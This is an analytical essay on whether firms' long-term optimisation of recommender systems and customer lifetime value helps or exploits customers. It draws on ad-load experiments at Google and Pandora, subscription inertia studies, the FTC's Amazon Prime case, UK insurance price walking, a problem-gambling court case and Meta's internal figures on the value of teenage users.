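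A lasting change in behaviour may not mean that a person's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a good cause. The campaign made the platform more engaging, even after it ended. Users may have been responding to a different feed rather than acting on new tastes. The types of content in their feeds had shifted, and this and other patterns suggested that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and kept serving them more of what they had engaged with.

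A feed can also conflict with people's values without having changed them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users and found that the ranking amplified posts at odds with the values those users said they held. They suggest that engagement and ranking may reinforce each other, but they haven't yet tested whether one causes the other.

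Commercial systems that optimise over long horizons could provide better evidence, but their owners rarely publish figures that show whether a system changed what customers want or got better at providing it. For example, Kuaishou's feed, which was trained to improve retention, slightly increased the number of daily users. The feed might have become better at finding videos people already liked, or people might have come to like the videos that bring them back. To find out, the company could show users of the old and new feeds the same unpersonalised list of videos and compare what they choose. If the new feed had only improved the matching, the two groups should make similar choices.

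## Does treating customers well pay in the long run?

Firms rarely publish evidence on whether their systems change what people want, but several have tested whether better treatment earns them more money. A good test randomly assigns customers to better or worse treatment, runs for months, and counts the people who leave or never sign up. The results vary a lot by type of business.

### When more advertising stops paying

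A search engine earns money when people click on advertisements, so showing more of them usually raises revenue at first. But someone who keeps clicking on poor advertisements may learn to ignore them all. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who all worked on Google's search advertising, call this "ads blindness" and explain how they measured it on Google's search page.

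To measure what users had learned, the Google team showed one group more advertisements than another for months, then showed both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned. Comparing the groups' revenue during the test wouldn't have isolated the learning, because the direct effect of the extra advertisements keeps changing with the season and with other updates to the system. To follow the learning during the test, the team also showed the extra advertisements to a new random sample of browsers each day and compared clicks in that sample with clicks in browsers that had been getting the extra advertisements all along.

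People's habits changed quickly at first and then levelled off. For ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, the team could approximate the learning with a curve of this type:

change in willingness to click after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the final change, which differed between tests, and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten.

Suppose that extra advertisements immediately raise revenue by 5% but eventually make people 8% less likely to click, and that half of this drop happens in the first 60 days. After two weeks, revenue is still up 3.7%. After 90 days it is down 0.4%, and in the long run it is down 3.4%. A firm that tests for only two weeks will add the advertisements and lose revenue in the long run.

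Google usually ran these tests for about three months. The team found that people's willingness to click depended on how relevant the advertisements they had already seen were and how good the linked pages were. In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues write that the cut was good for users and for the business, but they give no revenue figures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), their conference paper, suggests that cutting advertising across the internet could have a "long-term neutral, or even positive" effect on business, though a neutral effect would give a firm no financial reason to make the cut.

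The tests tracked people by browser cookie, and those who keep the same cookie for months may not be typical. The team thought this was unlikely to explain the results, since it wouldn't account for the link with quality. Changes to the look of the page were much harder to model, which is an important gap because a firm could also get more clicks by making advertisements harder to tell from search results.

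A firm may know what pays in the long run and still not act on it. In 2015, the year the paper came out, Google tested showing four advertisements at the top of its search results instead of three. According to The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020), some employees objected that this could make the results worse. An unnamed source said the company was under pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations.

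*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer test by Pandora, an internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising. The lightest schedule allowed three advertisements an hour and the heaviest twelve. Pandora often had no suitable advertisement to play, so the heaviest group heard only a little over twice as many as the lightest.

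People who got more advertisements listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and more of them had stopped listening by the final month. Their sensitivity to advertising was three times what a one-month test would have found. The test changed the number of advertisements only in the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, so it may have understated the effect.

Despite these losses, fewer advertisements might not earn Pandora more. If the company played 10% more advertisements an hour at the same price, its advertising revenue would fall only if listening fell by more than 9.1%. The extra advertisements also led more people to pay for the version without them. Older listeners were as likely to pay as to stop listening, according to a trade-body summary of an earlier version of the study (Price, 2018, *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads*). Pandora can therefore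 profit from making the free service worse for some people. The study doesn't give a clear answer on profit. Pandora let the researchers publish on the understanding that they wouldn't discuss what the results meant for company policy.

Pandora later varied advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening took over a year to settle at its new level, while paid subscriptions took less than six months. A six-month test would therefore measure the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening, making extra advertising look better than it is. Goli and colleagues write that Pandora could use the later results to shift advertisements from some users to others, earning more from subscriptions without earning less from advertising. They add that this might leave consumers worse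 off.

People don't always want fewer ads. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because they found the ads informative. Social feeds may be different. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement there as "often conflicting objectives".

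### Fewer notifications

Facebook's test of notifications is probably the best-known example of a company benefiting from patience. For a year, the company sent some users only a few notifications. Their usage fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than before. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023), an account by the company's own data scientists, explains that people needed a long time to change their habits, and that fewer interruptions led them to open the app more often on their own. The data scientists also report that users were more satisfied.

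If Facebook had stopped the test while usage was still down, it would have concluded that it needed to keep sending all those notifications. But the gain it measured was in engagement, as in the tests at Kuaishou and Pinterest. Higher satisfaction makes it more likely that users benefited, but a person who opens Facebook more often without being prompted could also have formed a habit they don't want.

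Instagram, which Meta also owns, applied the idea more selectively. Meta (2022) describes a system that sends fewer notifications to active users who would look at the same stories anyway (the "sure things" in uplift modelling). It has to keep notifying people who are active because of the notifications (the "persuadables"), since they might use Instagram less without them. That makes sense if the goal is engagement, but the people who keep getting notifications may include those who would most like a break.

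### When good advice drives customers away

Phone companies often try to keep customers by recommending a plan that suits them better. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a randomised trial in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least and gave the others no recommendation. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who got the advice left the company, compared with 6% of the others.

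According to Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone*, the trial covered 65,000 mobile phone users in South America, and the advice may have alerted some of them to how much they were spending. Ascarza and colleagues found support for that explanation and for another, that the campaign disturbed customers' inertia. Someone who has started comparing plans can easily go on to compare companies. Iyengar and Schleicher (2013) reported in *How firms can go wrong by offering the right service contract*, an earlier version of the paper, that most of the extra departures came from people who rejected the recommendation.

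Three months is too short to tell how much the advice cost the company. If the extra departures were a one-off, the company kept 90 customers for every 94 it would otherwise have had, a loss of about 4%. If the advised customers kept leaving at the higher rate forever, the simple CLV formula with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 gives a loss of about 32%. Customers who moved to a cheaper plan may also have stayed longer than they otherwise would have, eventually allowing the company to recover some of the money.

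The advice was probably good for customers, since those who followed it could pay less and those who left presumably found something they preferred. The 2013 version also reported simulations of targeted campaigns, in which choosing the right customers to contact mattered more for profit than finding the best plan for each one. A system trained to raise CLV would not contact customers who would leave if contacted, so they would keep overpaying.

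Contacting customers can also help keep them. In 2011, a cloud computing provider gave 366 of its 2,673 new customers guidance on the service's basic features. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* reports that this guidance halved the share of new customers who left in the first week and reduced the number of questions new customers asked by about a fifth. The guidance made the service more useful, whereas the phone company's advice showed people that they had been paying too much.

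A firm can also raise CLV just by contacting people, without improving anything for them. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, retention calls to customers who were likely to leave raised their lifetime value by 2.1%, and by 6.4% when the firm also called their friends. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is conformity, meaning that customers stayed because their friends did. If so, the higher CLV is weak evidence that the service suited them.

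### What forgotten subscriptions are worth

Einav and colleagues estimated that customers' inattention raises subscription services' revenue by 87% on average. At a service with that gain, about 47 cents of every dollar comes from people who would have cancelled if they had been paying attention. Card replacements work as a natural experiment, sorting people roughly at random, because their dates have little to do with whether the owner still wants the subscription.

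NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* finds that retention dropped sharply when people's cards were replaced a year after they signed up, then returned to its earlier rate of decline, reaching about 35% after two years. This suggests the new card didn't merely bring forward cancellations that were about to happen anyway, because then fewer people should have left in the following months. But Strulov-Shlain points out that renewing may take effort too, so some of those who dropped out may have wanted to stay but not got round to entering their new card details.

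The cost falls unevenly. In a 2023 version of the paper, Einav and colleagues found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

These estimates leave out anyone who refuses to subscribe because they expect to forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for such people among the readers of a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, the newspaper offered trial subscriptions to 1.39 million readers who had reached its paywall. It randomly varied the trial's length (two or four weeks), its price (free or €0.99) and whether it renewed automatically. Automatic renewals cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. The other trials ended unless the reader chose to continue. To cancel, subscribers had to phone, write or use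 a contact page.

Automatic renewal reduced the number of people who subscribed during the trial period by 35%. For a few months afterwards, readers offered it spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than readers whose trials ended automatically, because so many who accepted didn't cancel. After a year, the readers whose trials ended automatically were ahead on days subscribed. By April 2020, the groups offered automatic renewal had 23% fewer readers who had ever subscribed.

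Many subscribers kept on by automatic renewal weren't reading the newspaper. Among people who took the two-week trial for €0.99, 85 were still subscribed after an automatic renewal. Only about half of them visited the site in the next two weeks, compared with 91% of the 75 who had actively chosen to continue. Both groups were small.

Miller and colleagues estimated that a forgetful subscriber who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, someone who plans to cancel at the end of a free trial will pay for an average of 5.7 unwanted months, or about €175 at the newspaper's prices. Just under half of readers were forgetful in this way, and about nine in ten of those knew it and took it into account. Those who didn't know it made up only 4% of all readers, but as many as 20% of automatic-renewal subscribers in the first months at full price. Research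 on existing customers, such as the study of gym members, can therefore make people in general seem more naive than they are.

The newspaper lost subscribers by offering automatic renewal, but it didn't clearly lose money. Revenue per reader averaged 29 cents across all groups and was about 2.5 cents higher with automatic renewal, though the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16. Miller and colleagues also simulated a system that chooses the offer for each reader based on their past browsing. It would offer automatic renewal to 11% of readers if set to maximize subscribers, and to 79% if set to maximize revenue.

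Miller and colleagues conclude that automatic cancellation may be better for both the firm and its customers in the long run. They may be right, since automatic renewal's revenue advantage was shrinking and extra subscribers can bring in advertising money. But the revenue figures didn't yet show this after 20 months. The size of the effect on subscribers is uncertain too. In an April 2023 draft based on two million readers, Miller and colleagues had estimated the loss of subscribers at only 10%.

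### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how easily customers could notice bad treatment, what they could do about it, and how long the researchers followed them.

| Better treatment | Did customers notice the problem? | How could they respond? | Length of test | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: better or fewer advertisements | Yes, after clicking | Stop clicking | About 3 months | Neutral or positive, according to Google |
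| Pandora: fewer advertisements | Yes, but they adjusted slowly | Listen less, leave or pay | 21 months | More listening, fewer paid subscriptions |
| Facebook: fewer notifications | Yes | Use the app less | 1 year | More use |
| Phone company: advice on cheaper plans | Often only after the advice | Change plan or leave | 3 months | More customers left |
| Newspaper: trials that end automatically | Yes, before signing up | Refuse the offer | About 20 months | More subscribers, slightly less revenue |

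A Google user finds out within seconds that an advertisement was useless and can easily ignore the next one. Google then loses money even if the user doesn't leave or consciously decide anything. People who have forgotten a subscription get no such reminder. The replacement card and the phone company's advice did make customers notice what they were paying for, and in both cases people left. Treating customers well pays when they can feel the difference as they use the product, but it loses the firm money when the firm was earning more because they hadn't noticed something.

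Pandora's listeners were in between, because they could hear every advertisement but took more than a year to fully adjust their listening. Goli and colleagues suggest that a small change in the amount of advertising is harder to notice than a change in price, and that listening habits take time to change.

The newspaper's readers protected themselves before signing up, when it was easy. They could do this because the terms were clear. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 people, 98 correctly identified whether the trial would renew. Readers couldn't have protected themselves this way if the newspaper had hidden the renewal terms or made cancelling harder after they joined. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people avoid unfavourable terms they can see, but it doesn't show that they are safe from hidden terms or later changes.

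A longer test helps only if customers eventually notice how they are being treated. Automatic renewal looked better for the newspaper one month after its trial subscriptions ended, but no longer did a year later. However, a subscriber who never remembers to cancel will look more valuable the longer the firm tracks their payments.

Firms also have to count the people who turned down their offers. Among readers who took a trial, the share who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. A CLV model trained only on people who took a trial would therefore strongly favour automatic renewal.

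### Which results firms publish

Google, Pandora and Facebook all tested their own products, and employees of each firm helped write up the results. A company has good reason to publish a finding that treating customers well is profitable, but it will probably keep quiet if it finds the opposite, since publishing that would annoy customers and might draw regulators' attention.

This kind of bias can badly distort the overall picture. Suppose 100 firms test a kinder policy, and it pays for 30 of them. If half of those 30 publish their results, but only 5% of the other 70 do, about 81% of the published tests will show that the policy pays, even if every test is sound. The large randomised trials at Google and Pandora are still strong evidence about those two firms, but they don't show how often other firms would get the same result.

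Google's account is more convincing than an announcement alone because the company acted on its findings by halving its mobile advertising. Outsiders have less evidence for judging the Pandora trial. Reiley (2018) registered the trial publicly two years after it ended and four days after the date on the paper's first version. That was too late for readers to use the registration to check that the researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to measure.

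Firms sometimes allow research that could embarrass them. The newspaper's publisher approached Miller and colleagues because it wanted more subscribers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, and asked to remain anonymous. Einav and colleagues used data from a payment card network, so they could estimate what sellers earn from customers' inattention without relying on the sellers to report it.

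## What do the subscription, insurance and gambling cases show?

Firms choose which experiments to publish, but regulators and courts can make them explain decisions they would rather keep private. Cases about subscriptions, insurance and gambling show how firms earned more from customers who were doing badly. The cases don't show how common this is, because regulators tend to pursue the worst conduct they can find.

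### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Amazon's Prime membership costs $139 a year in the United States. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025), members spend more and shop more often than non-members. Keen shoppers are more likely to join, so Prime may not cause all of the difference. But if Prime causes any of it, Amazon loses more than the fee when a member cancels.

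In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. The FTC alleged that shoppers often had trouble finding the option to buy something without joining, and that the button to complete a purchase sometimes didn't clearly state that it also started a recurring subscription.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Quartz reports that this process was in place from 2016 to April 2023. *FTC Slams Amazon with Lawsuit Over Prime Subscriptions* describes the steps alleged in the complaint. A subscriber first had to search several drop-down menus and columns of options for a button labelled "End Membership". The button instead led to pages that advertised Prime, summarised the services the subscriber had used, offered a switch between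 monthly and annual payment, and promoted discounts. Some links took people out of the process, for example to a page where they could only turn off automatic renewal. The alternative was to contact customer service. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", after Homer's very long poem about the Trojan War.

The FTC's complaint also alleged that Amazon's leaders knowingly "slowed, avoided, and even undid" changes that would have reduced the number of people signed up without their consent, because those changes would also have hurt profits, according to Light Reading's *Amazon duped consumers into buying Amazon Prime, FTC claims*. Internal documents obtained by the news site Insider showed that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime*.

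If 5% of the film service's subscribers cancel each month, a 14% fall in cancellations lowers that rate to 4.3% and, at a $10 margin, raises each subscriber's CLV from $168 to about $190. The 14% comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at Amazon may have contributed to the fall. Some subscribers may also have stayed because they were happy with a discount.

Amazon called the FTC's claims false. It settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a jury trial, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The FTC (2025) announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and stop its unlawful enrolment and cancellation practices. The order also covers two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, and lasts for ten years. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), neither the company nor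 the executives admitted guilt. Amazon said it works hard to make joining and cancelling "clear and simple".

Refunds were capped at $51 a person, or a little over four months of the annual fee, so they don't measure what people lost. Paper Clips' *FTC secures $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over Prime practices* reports an estimated 35 million affected customers. On that estimate, the whole settlement cost Amazon about $71 per customer, or roughly six months of fees. If the average affected customer paid for more than six unwanted months, Amazon collected more in fees than the settlement cost it, although it also had to pay for any services those customers used.

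In the FTC's case, designers built the pages, and managers allegedly kept them because they were profitable. If a learning system had instead made cancelling more difficult, as in the shop example, it would be harder to prove that anyone intended the result, because there might be no record of a manager rejecting a fix.

### Raising the price of loyalty

Prediction played a much larger part in British home and motor insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, began a study of its pricing in October 2018. The study's interim report, *General insurance pricing practices*, divides the price into the expected cost of the customer's claims, the firm's own costs and the margin the firm wants to earn. Most of the firms studied set that margin for each individual customer, so two people with the same house and the same risk of a burst pipe could pay different prices.

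According to Financial Institutions News, the final report found that firms raised customers' prices at successive renewals, a practice called "price walking", and aimed the increases at people who were less likely to switch. Firms also made it hard to stop automatic renewal. Most customers didn't know about price walking.

A lifetime value calculation shows why this pays. Suppose Ann and Bill each cost an insurer £300 a year to cover, including its expenses. Ann compares prices every year and Bill rarely does. The insurer can offer each of them renewal at £310 or £340, and will keep that price in later years. The customer's value from the next renewal onwards is rm / (1 − γr), where r is the chance of renewing each year at that price, m is the yearly margin and γ is the discount factor, 0.95 a year.

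| | Chance of renewing at £310 | Chance of renewing at £340 | Value at £310 | Value at £340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 10% | £14 | £4 |
| Bill | 85% | 82% | £44 | £148 |

The insurer does best by offering Ann £310 and Bill £340. Bill pays more because he is loyal, although he costs no more to insure. Looking further ahead makes the firm more careful with Ann, who would leave, but gives it no reason to be careful with Bill. The firm doesn't need to know whether he stays because he is busy, ill, or bad at using comparison websites, or for some other reason.

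Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study*, an economic consultancy's reading of the FCA's interim findings, reports that margins rose steadily the longer a customer stayed, and that home policies set to renew automatically tended to cost more. One third of the customers who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That figure suggests that firms were charging vulnerable people more only if the share was lower among customers who paid ordinary prices.

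The final report counted six million policyholders paying high or very high margins, and attributed some of this to harmful pricing. According to Oxera, a margin is high when the premium is more than 50% above the competitive one. If all six million paid premiums that high, they overpaid by a total of at least £300 million a year for every £100 of the average competitive premium.

The industry's best defence is that the FCA found no evidence of excessive profits among insurers. The example shows how this can be true even though customers like Bill overpay. Suppose half of new customers are like Ann and half are like Bill, and the insurer can't tell them apart until they renew. It expects to earn an average of about £77 from each customer in later years, discounted to today, so it can sell the first year's cover for £223 and still break even. Competition for new customers pushes the price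 towards that level. As with the hotel guests who paid for extras, much of what Bill overpays funds lower prices for people who shop around.

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices Final Report* (2020) proposed a package of remedies. According to Actuarial Post's *Willis Towers Watson comments on the FCA GI pricing report*, the main one would bar insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer using the same sales channel. Graham Wright of Willis Towers Watson, which advises insurers, said the industry would "no doubt welcome" a proposed outcome to the long investigation. The FCA published its final rules in May 2021, and the ban on higher renewal prices took effect in January 2022.

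In the example, an insurer that has to charge everyone the same price breaks even at £300. Bill saves £40 a year, while a new customer pays £77 more than before. The FCA warned in *General Insurance Pricing* that prices for new customers might rise and that fewer people might shop around. The rule therefore protects people who don't switch, partly at the expense of those who do. It also spares people like Ann some of the effort they had to make every year to avoid overpaying.

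The rule limits what a firm can do with a prediction of loyalty, but it doesn't make the prediction less accurate. As proposed, it compared the renewal price with the price the same person would get as a new customer. An insurer could still charge someone more from the start if it expected that person to be loyal. That would be harder, since people buying a new policy are more likely to compare prices.

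The harm in this case came from both a model's estimates of who would tolerate a higher price and managers' decision to use those estimates in setting margins. The managers could have used the same estimates to find loyal customers and offer them a cheaper policy.

### Marketing to a problem gambler

A subscriber who forgets to cancel loses a fixed fee each month, and a loyal insurance customer usually gets one price rise a year. A gambler can lose far more in a single night. Gambling operators can score customers by how much they expect to earn from them. VIP schemes give the most valuable customers extra bonuses, hospitality or a personal account manager, and so can reward someone for spending that is ruining them.

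In a long-running English case, a problem gambler whom the courts call RTM sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over their profiling and targeted marketing between 2017 and early 2019. He said that these practices fed his compulsion and made him lose more than he otherwise would have.

The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) sets out the facts. RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a notice about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The firm's records show that he changed his marketing preferences on 26 July, which he didn't remember doing, and direct marketing began two days later. In April 2018, the firm asked customers to consent again under new data protection rules. Its records show that he ticked four boxes saying he had read, understood and accepted its terms and privacy notice. He told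 the court that if he had ticked them, it was to make the material go away.

The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that RTM understood little, if anything, about how the firm used his online behaviour in models that targeted marketing at him. Evidence considered on appeal showed that the firm built its customer profiles mainly from customers' transactions. It used information from cookies to advertise on other websites and social media, but there was no evidence that it did so for the emails, phone calls and special offers RTM complained about. A betting firm can therefore learn a lot about customers without tracking them across other websites. *The Data Brief*, a bulletin by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, called the firm's profiling and marketing "exceptionally sophisticated".

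The firm replied that customers could always choose whether to take part in its marketing, and that it had obtained consent to cookies in line with the norms of the time. On appeal, it accepted that its cookie consent method had been inadequate before the 2018 update. It also argued that its legitimate business interests allowed it to profile customers.

In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Collins Rice found that he had wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it", but that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his consent fell below the legal standard. She thought such marketing could fairly be called dangerous for a small minority of online gamblers.

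The Court of Appeal overturned her decision in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box, and that a court should judge whether it was free, specific, informed and unambiguous from the dealings between the two sides, not from what the customer was thinking. Otherwise, he reasoned, no firm could be sure of complying with the law, since it can't know about every customer's addiction, and firms in other industries, such as alcohol, would face the same risk. He also noted that the law generally holds adults with legal capacity to their decisions, even unwise or irrational ones.

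Warby's test is workable for firms, but it separates legal consent from customer welfare. RTM's consent could still count even if he would have refused on reflection. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court gave RTM permission for part of his appeal on 28 September 2026. One of the issues he raised is whether consent has a subjective element.

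No court has yet decided whether the marketing made RTM gamble more, or how much it cost him. The Supreme Court's summary says only that he lost "large sums". Collins Rice left compensation for a later stage, and RTM's claim that the firm used his data unfairly is also still open. There is good evidence that a model helped to target a problem gambler, but it doesn't yet show how much harm the targeting did.

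### Why spending models find compulsive gamblers

The appeal judgment doesn't give the share of the firm's revenue that came from problem gamblers. Even if they are a small minority of customers, they can provide a large part of the revenue and be most of the members of a VIP scheme.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 customers, of whom 200 gamble compulsively. The median ordinary customer loses £10 a month and the median compulsive one loses £150. Within each group, losses follow the same kind of skewed curve as returning shoppers' spending, with σ = 1.2. Average monthly losses are about £21 for ordinary customers and £308 for compulsive ones.

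The compulsive gamblers are 2% of customers but provide about 23% of revenue. If the operator gives VIP status to everyone who loses more than £250 a month, about 103 people qualify, and about 67 of them (65%) gamble compulsively. These numbers depend on how much the two groups' losses differ. If the typical compulsive gambler lost only £30 a month, compulsive gamblers would make up about 18% of the VIPs, still nine times their share of all customers.

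The operator's model scores customers on whatever predicts spending, and compulsion causes people to spend. Signs of a gambling problem, such as betting more often, raising stakes or returning soon after a heavy loss, will therefore tend to raise a customer's score, even though the model has no data on who is compulsive. A rich person who enjoys betting and can easily afford it may get the same score. The model isn't built to separate the two, because their money is worth the same to the firm.

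Choosing customers by uplift instead of by total spending can still direct bonuses to compulsive gamblers. Suppose a £10 bonus makes every customer lose 20% more over the next month. The ordinary customer loses an extra £4 on average, so the firm is £6 worse off. The compulsive customer loses an extra £62, so the firm gains £52. A system trained on these results will learn to target compulsive gamblers, even though the bonus has the same proportional effect on everyone. If compulsive gamblers also find the bonus harder to resist, as Collins Rice's findings about RTM suggest, the difference will be larger.

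A longer horizon does not necessarily remove the incentive to target compulsive gamblers, even though they may run out of money or quit. RTM had overcome his problem by early 2019. Suppose compulsive customers have a monthly retention rate of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for ordinary ones, so that they stay for an average of five months instead of 50. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the operator's costs, the average compulsive customer is still worth about £1,480 and the average ordinary one about £690. The firm would therefore earn more by finding a new compulsive gambler than by keeping an ordinary one ten times as long.

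As with tiered customer service, the scores can be self-fulfilling, because the operator gives high scorers bonuses that may lead them to gamble more. Restricting the model to customers who consented to marketing wouldn't prevent this, because someone who craves the marketing is likely to consent.

### Does the firm have to know?

A value score estimates how much money an operator will receive from a customer, but it doesn't identify whether the customer has a gambling disorder. This matters because the operator's legal position can depend on what it knew. Sky Betting's lawyers accepted that a gambling company couldn't rely on its legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" about the problem. The trial judge made no finding that Sky Betting had such grounds.

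The Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a firm's knowledge affects whether a customer has consented. But Warby thought using someone's data might still be unfair if the firm knew, or should have known, that something had compromised the person's ability to choose. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took a similar position when it updated its guidance in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent*.

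A separate case has made it harder to sue gambling operators for negligence. *High Court Dismisses Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026) reports that the court rejected a claim over the death of Luke Ashton, ruling that Betfair's operator owed him no duty of care. A legal expert quoted in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) said the ruling narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder.

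RTM has also argued that his data revealed a gambling problem and so should have had the extra legal protection given to health data. The Court of Appeal didn't need to decide this. If he is right, a firm could hold evidence of someone's addiction even if no employee had looked for it.

A gambling operator that can predict next month's losses from past bets could probably use the same records to identify many customers with gambling problems. But doing so might count as knowing about those problems, and the operator would then have to stop marketing to some of its most profitable customers. If the law considers only what a firm actually knew, the firm has a financial reason not to build a model that identifies them. A rule based on what the firm should have known would weaken that incentive, provided courts expect firms to look for signs of harm as carefully as they look for signs of future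 spending.

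## What do the cases against social media platforms show?

Gambling operators earn what their customers lose, whereas social media companies charge most users nothing and sell advertisers the chance to reach them. They can still estimate how much money each user will bring in. Lawsuits have made many of their internal documents public, including one with an estimate of how much a 13-year-old user is worth to the company.

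### The lifetime value of a teenager

In 2023, a group of American states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over harm to children. In paragraph 84 of their complaint, they quote a 2018 email that puts the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at roughly $270 and calls this figure core to business decisions. In paragraph 85, they contrast the email with Senate testimony by a Meta executive, who denied that the company thinks about young users in this way. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) lists a different source for the figure, slides from September 2018 about teenagers' "Opportunity Cost and Lifetime Value".

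Firms routinely use lifetime value to limit what they spend on attracting customers, so calculating one for teenagers isn't damning in itself. But the figure also shows how much the firm gains by keeping them. If 98% of teenagers stay from one month to the next and γ = 0.99, a value of $270 implies a margin of about $8 a month. Raising retention to 99% would add about $134 to the value of each teenager.

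Two months after the slides, Meta staff wrote a report titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones are the Best Ones". The states' lawyer told the court that the report found children who joined earlier stayed longer and generated more money (International Business Times UK, *'The Young Ones Are the Best Ones' Memo Exposed*, 2026). Bridgette Norring, an online safety campaigner whose son died from a counterfeit pill that she says he bought through Snapchat, gave a Senate subcommittee a packet of such documents. One document she quotes says that people who joined Facebook as "tweens", aged about 10 to 12, had the "highest long term retention out of all age groups", although Facebook's minimum age is 13 (Norring, *Testimony*, 2026).

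This doesn't prove that recruiting more tweens would have given Meta more loyal users. Children who got round the age limit may have been unusually keen, and might have stayed just as long if they had joined at 13. News reports differ on what a later review of 11-year-olds found. International Business Times UK reports that they were four times as likely as older users to keep returning to Facebook, while Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* compares their loyalty to Instagram with that of people using competing apps. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Tech Brew's *Meta’s what-if for tweens* (2026) said the company's early work on tweens helped inform Messenger Kids, a service that parents manage.

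Like the gambling operator, Meta had a reason not to find out too much about its users. In a 2020 chat in Norring's packet, an employee designing a survey understood that staff couldn't ask whether people were under 13 "because it means we'd have to delete their account". Meta did remove some under-age users, for example when they changed their date of birth to show they were under 13.

### How a feed turns attention into revenue

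A feed can't show everything, so a ranking system decides what comes first. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + …

The system learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from this user and a 1% chance of getting a comment, so it scores 0.30. A post that starts an argument has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.54 and appears first. If a comment counted for less than 4, the photo would appear first.

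Advertisements appear between the posts, so people who see more posts also see more advertisements. The company also uses what they do with each post to help choose which advertisements to show them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024 came from marketers advertising to users of Facebook and Instagram. In the CLV formula, longer sessions raise the margin m, and users who return more often usually have a higher retention rate r. If a teenager worth $270 saw 10% more posts, and advertising revenue from them rose in proportion, their value would rise by about $27.

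Managers accordingly set targets for how long people used the platforms. A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Court filings cited by the Hindustan Times describe a target of 40 minutes a day per Instagram user in 2023, with plans to reach 46 by 2026. In 2013, YouTube's goal was to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that the company focused on maximising "value" to users, according to Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*.

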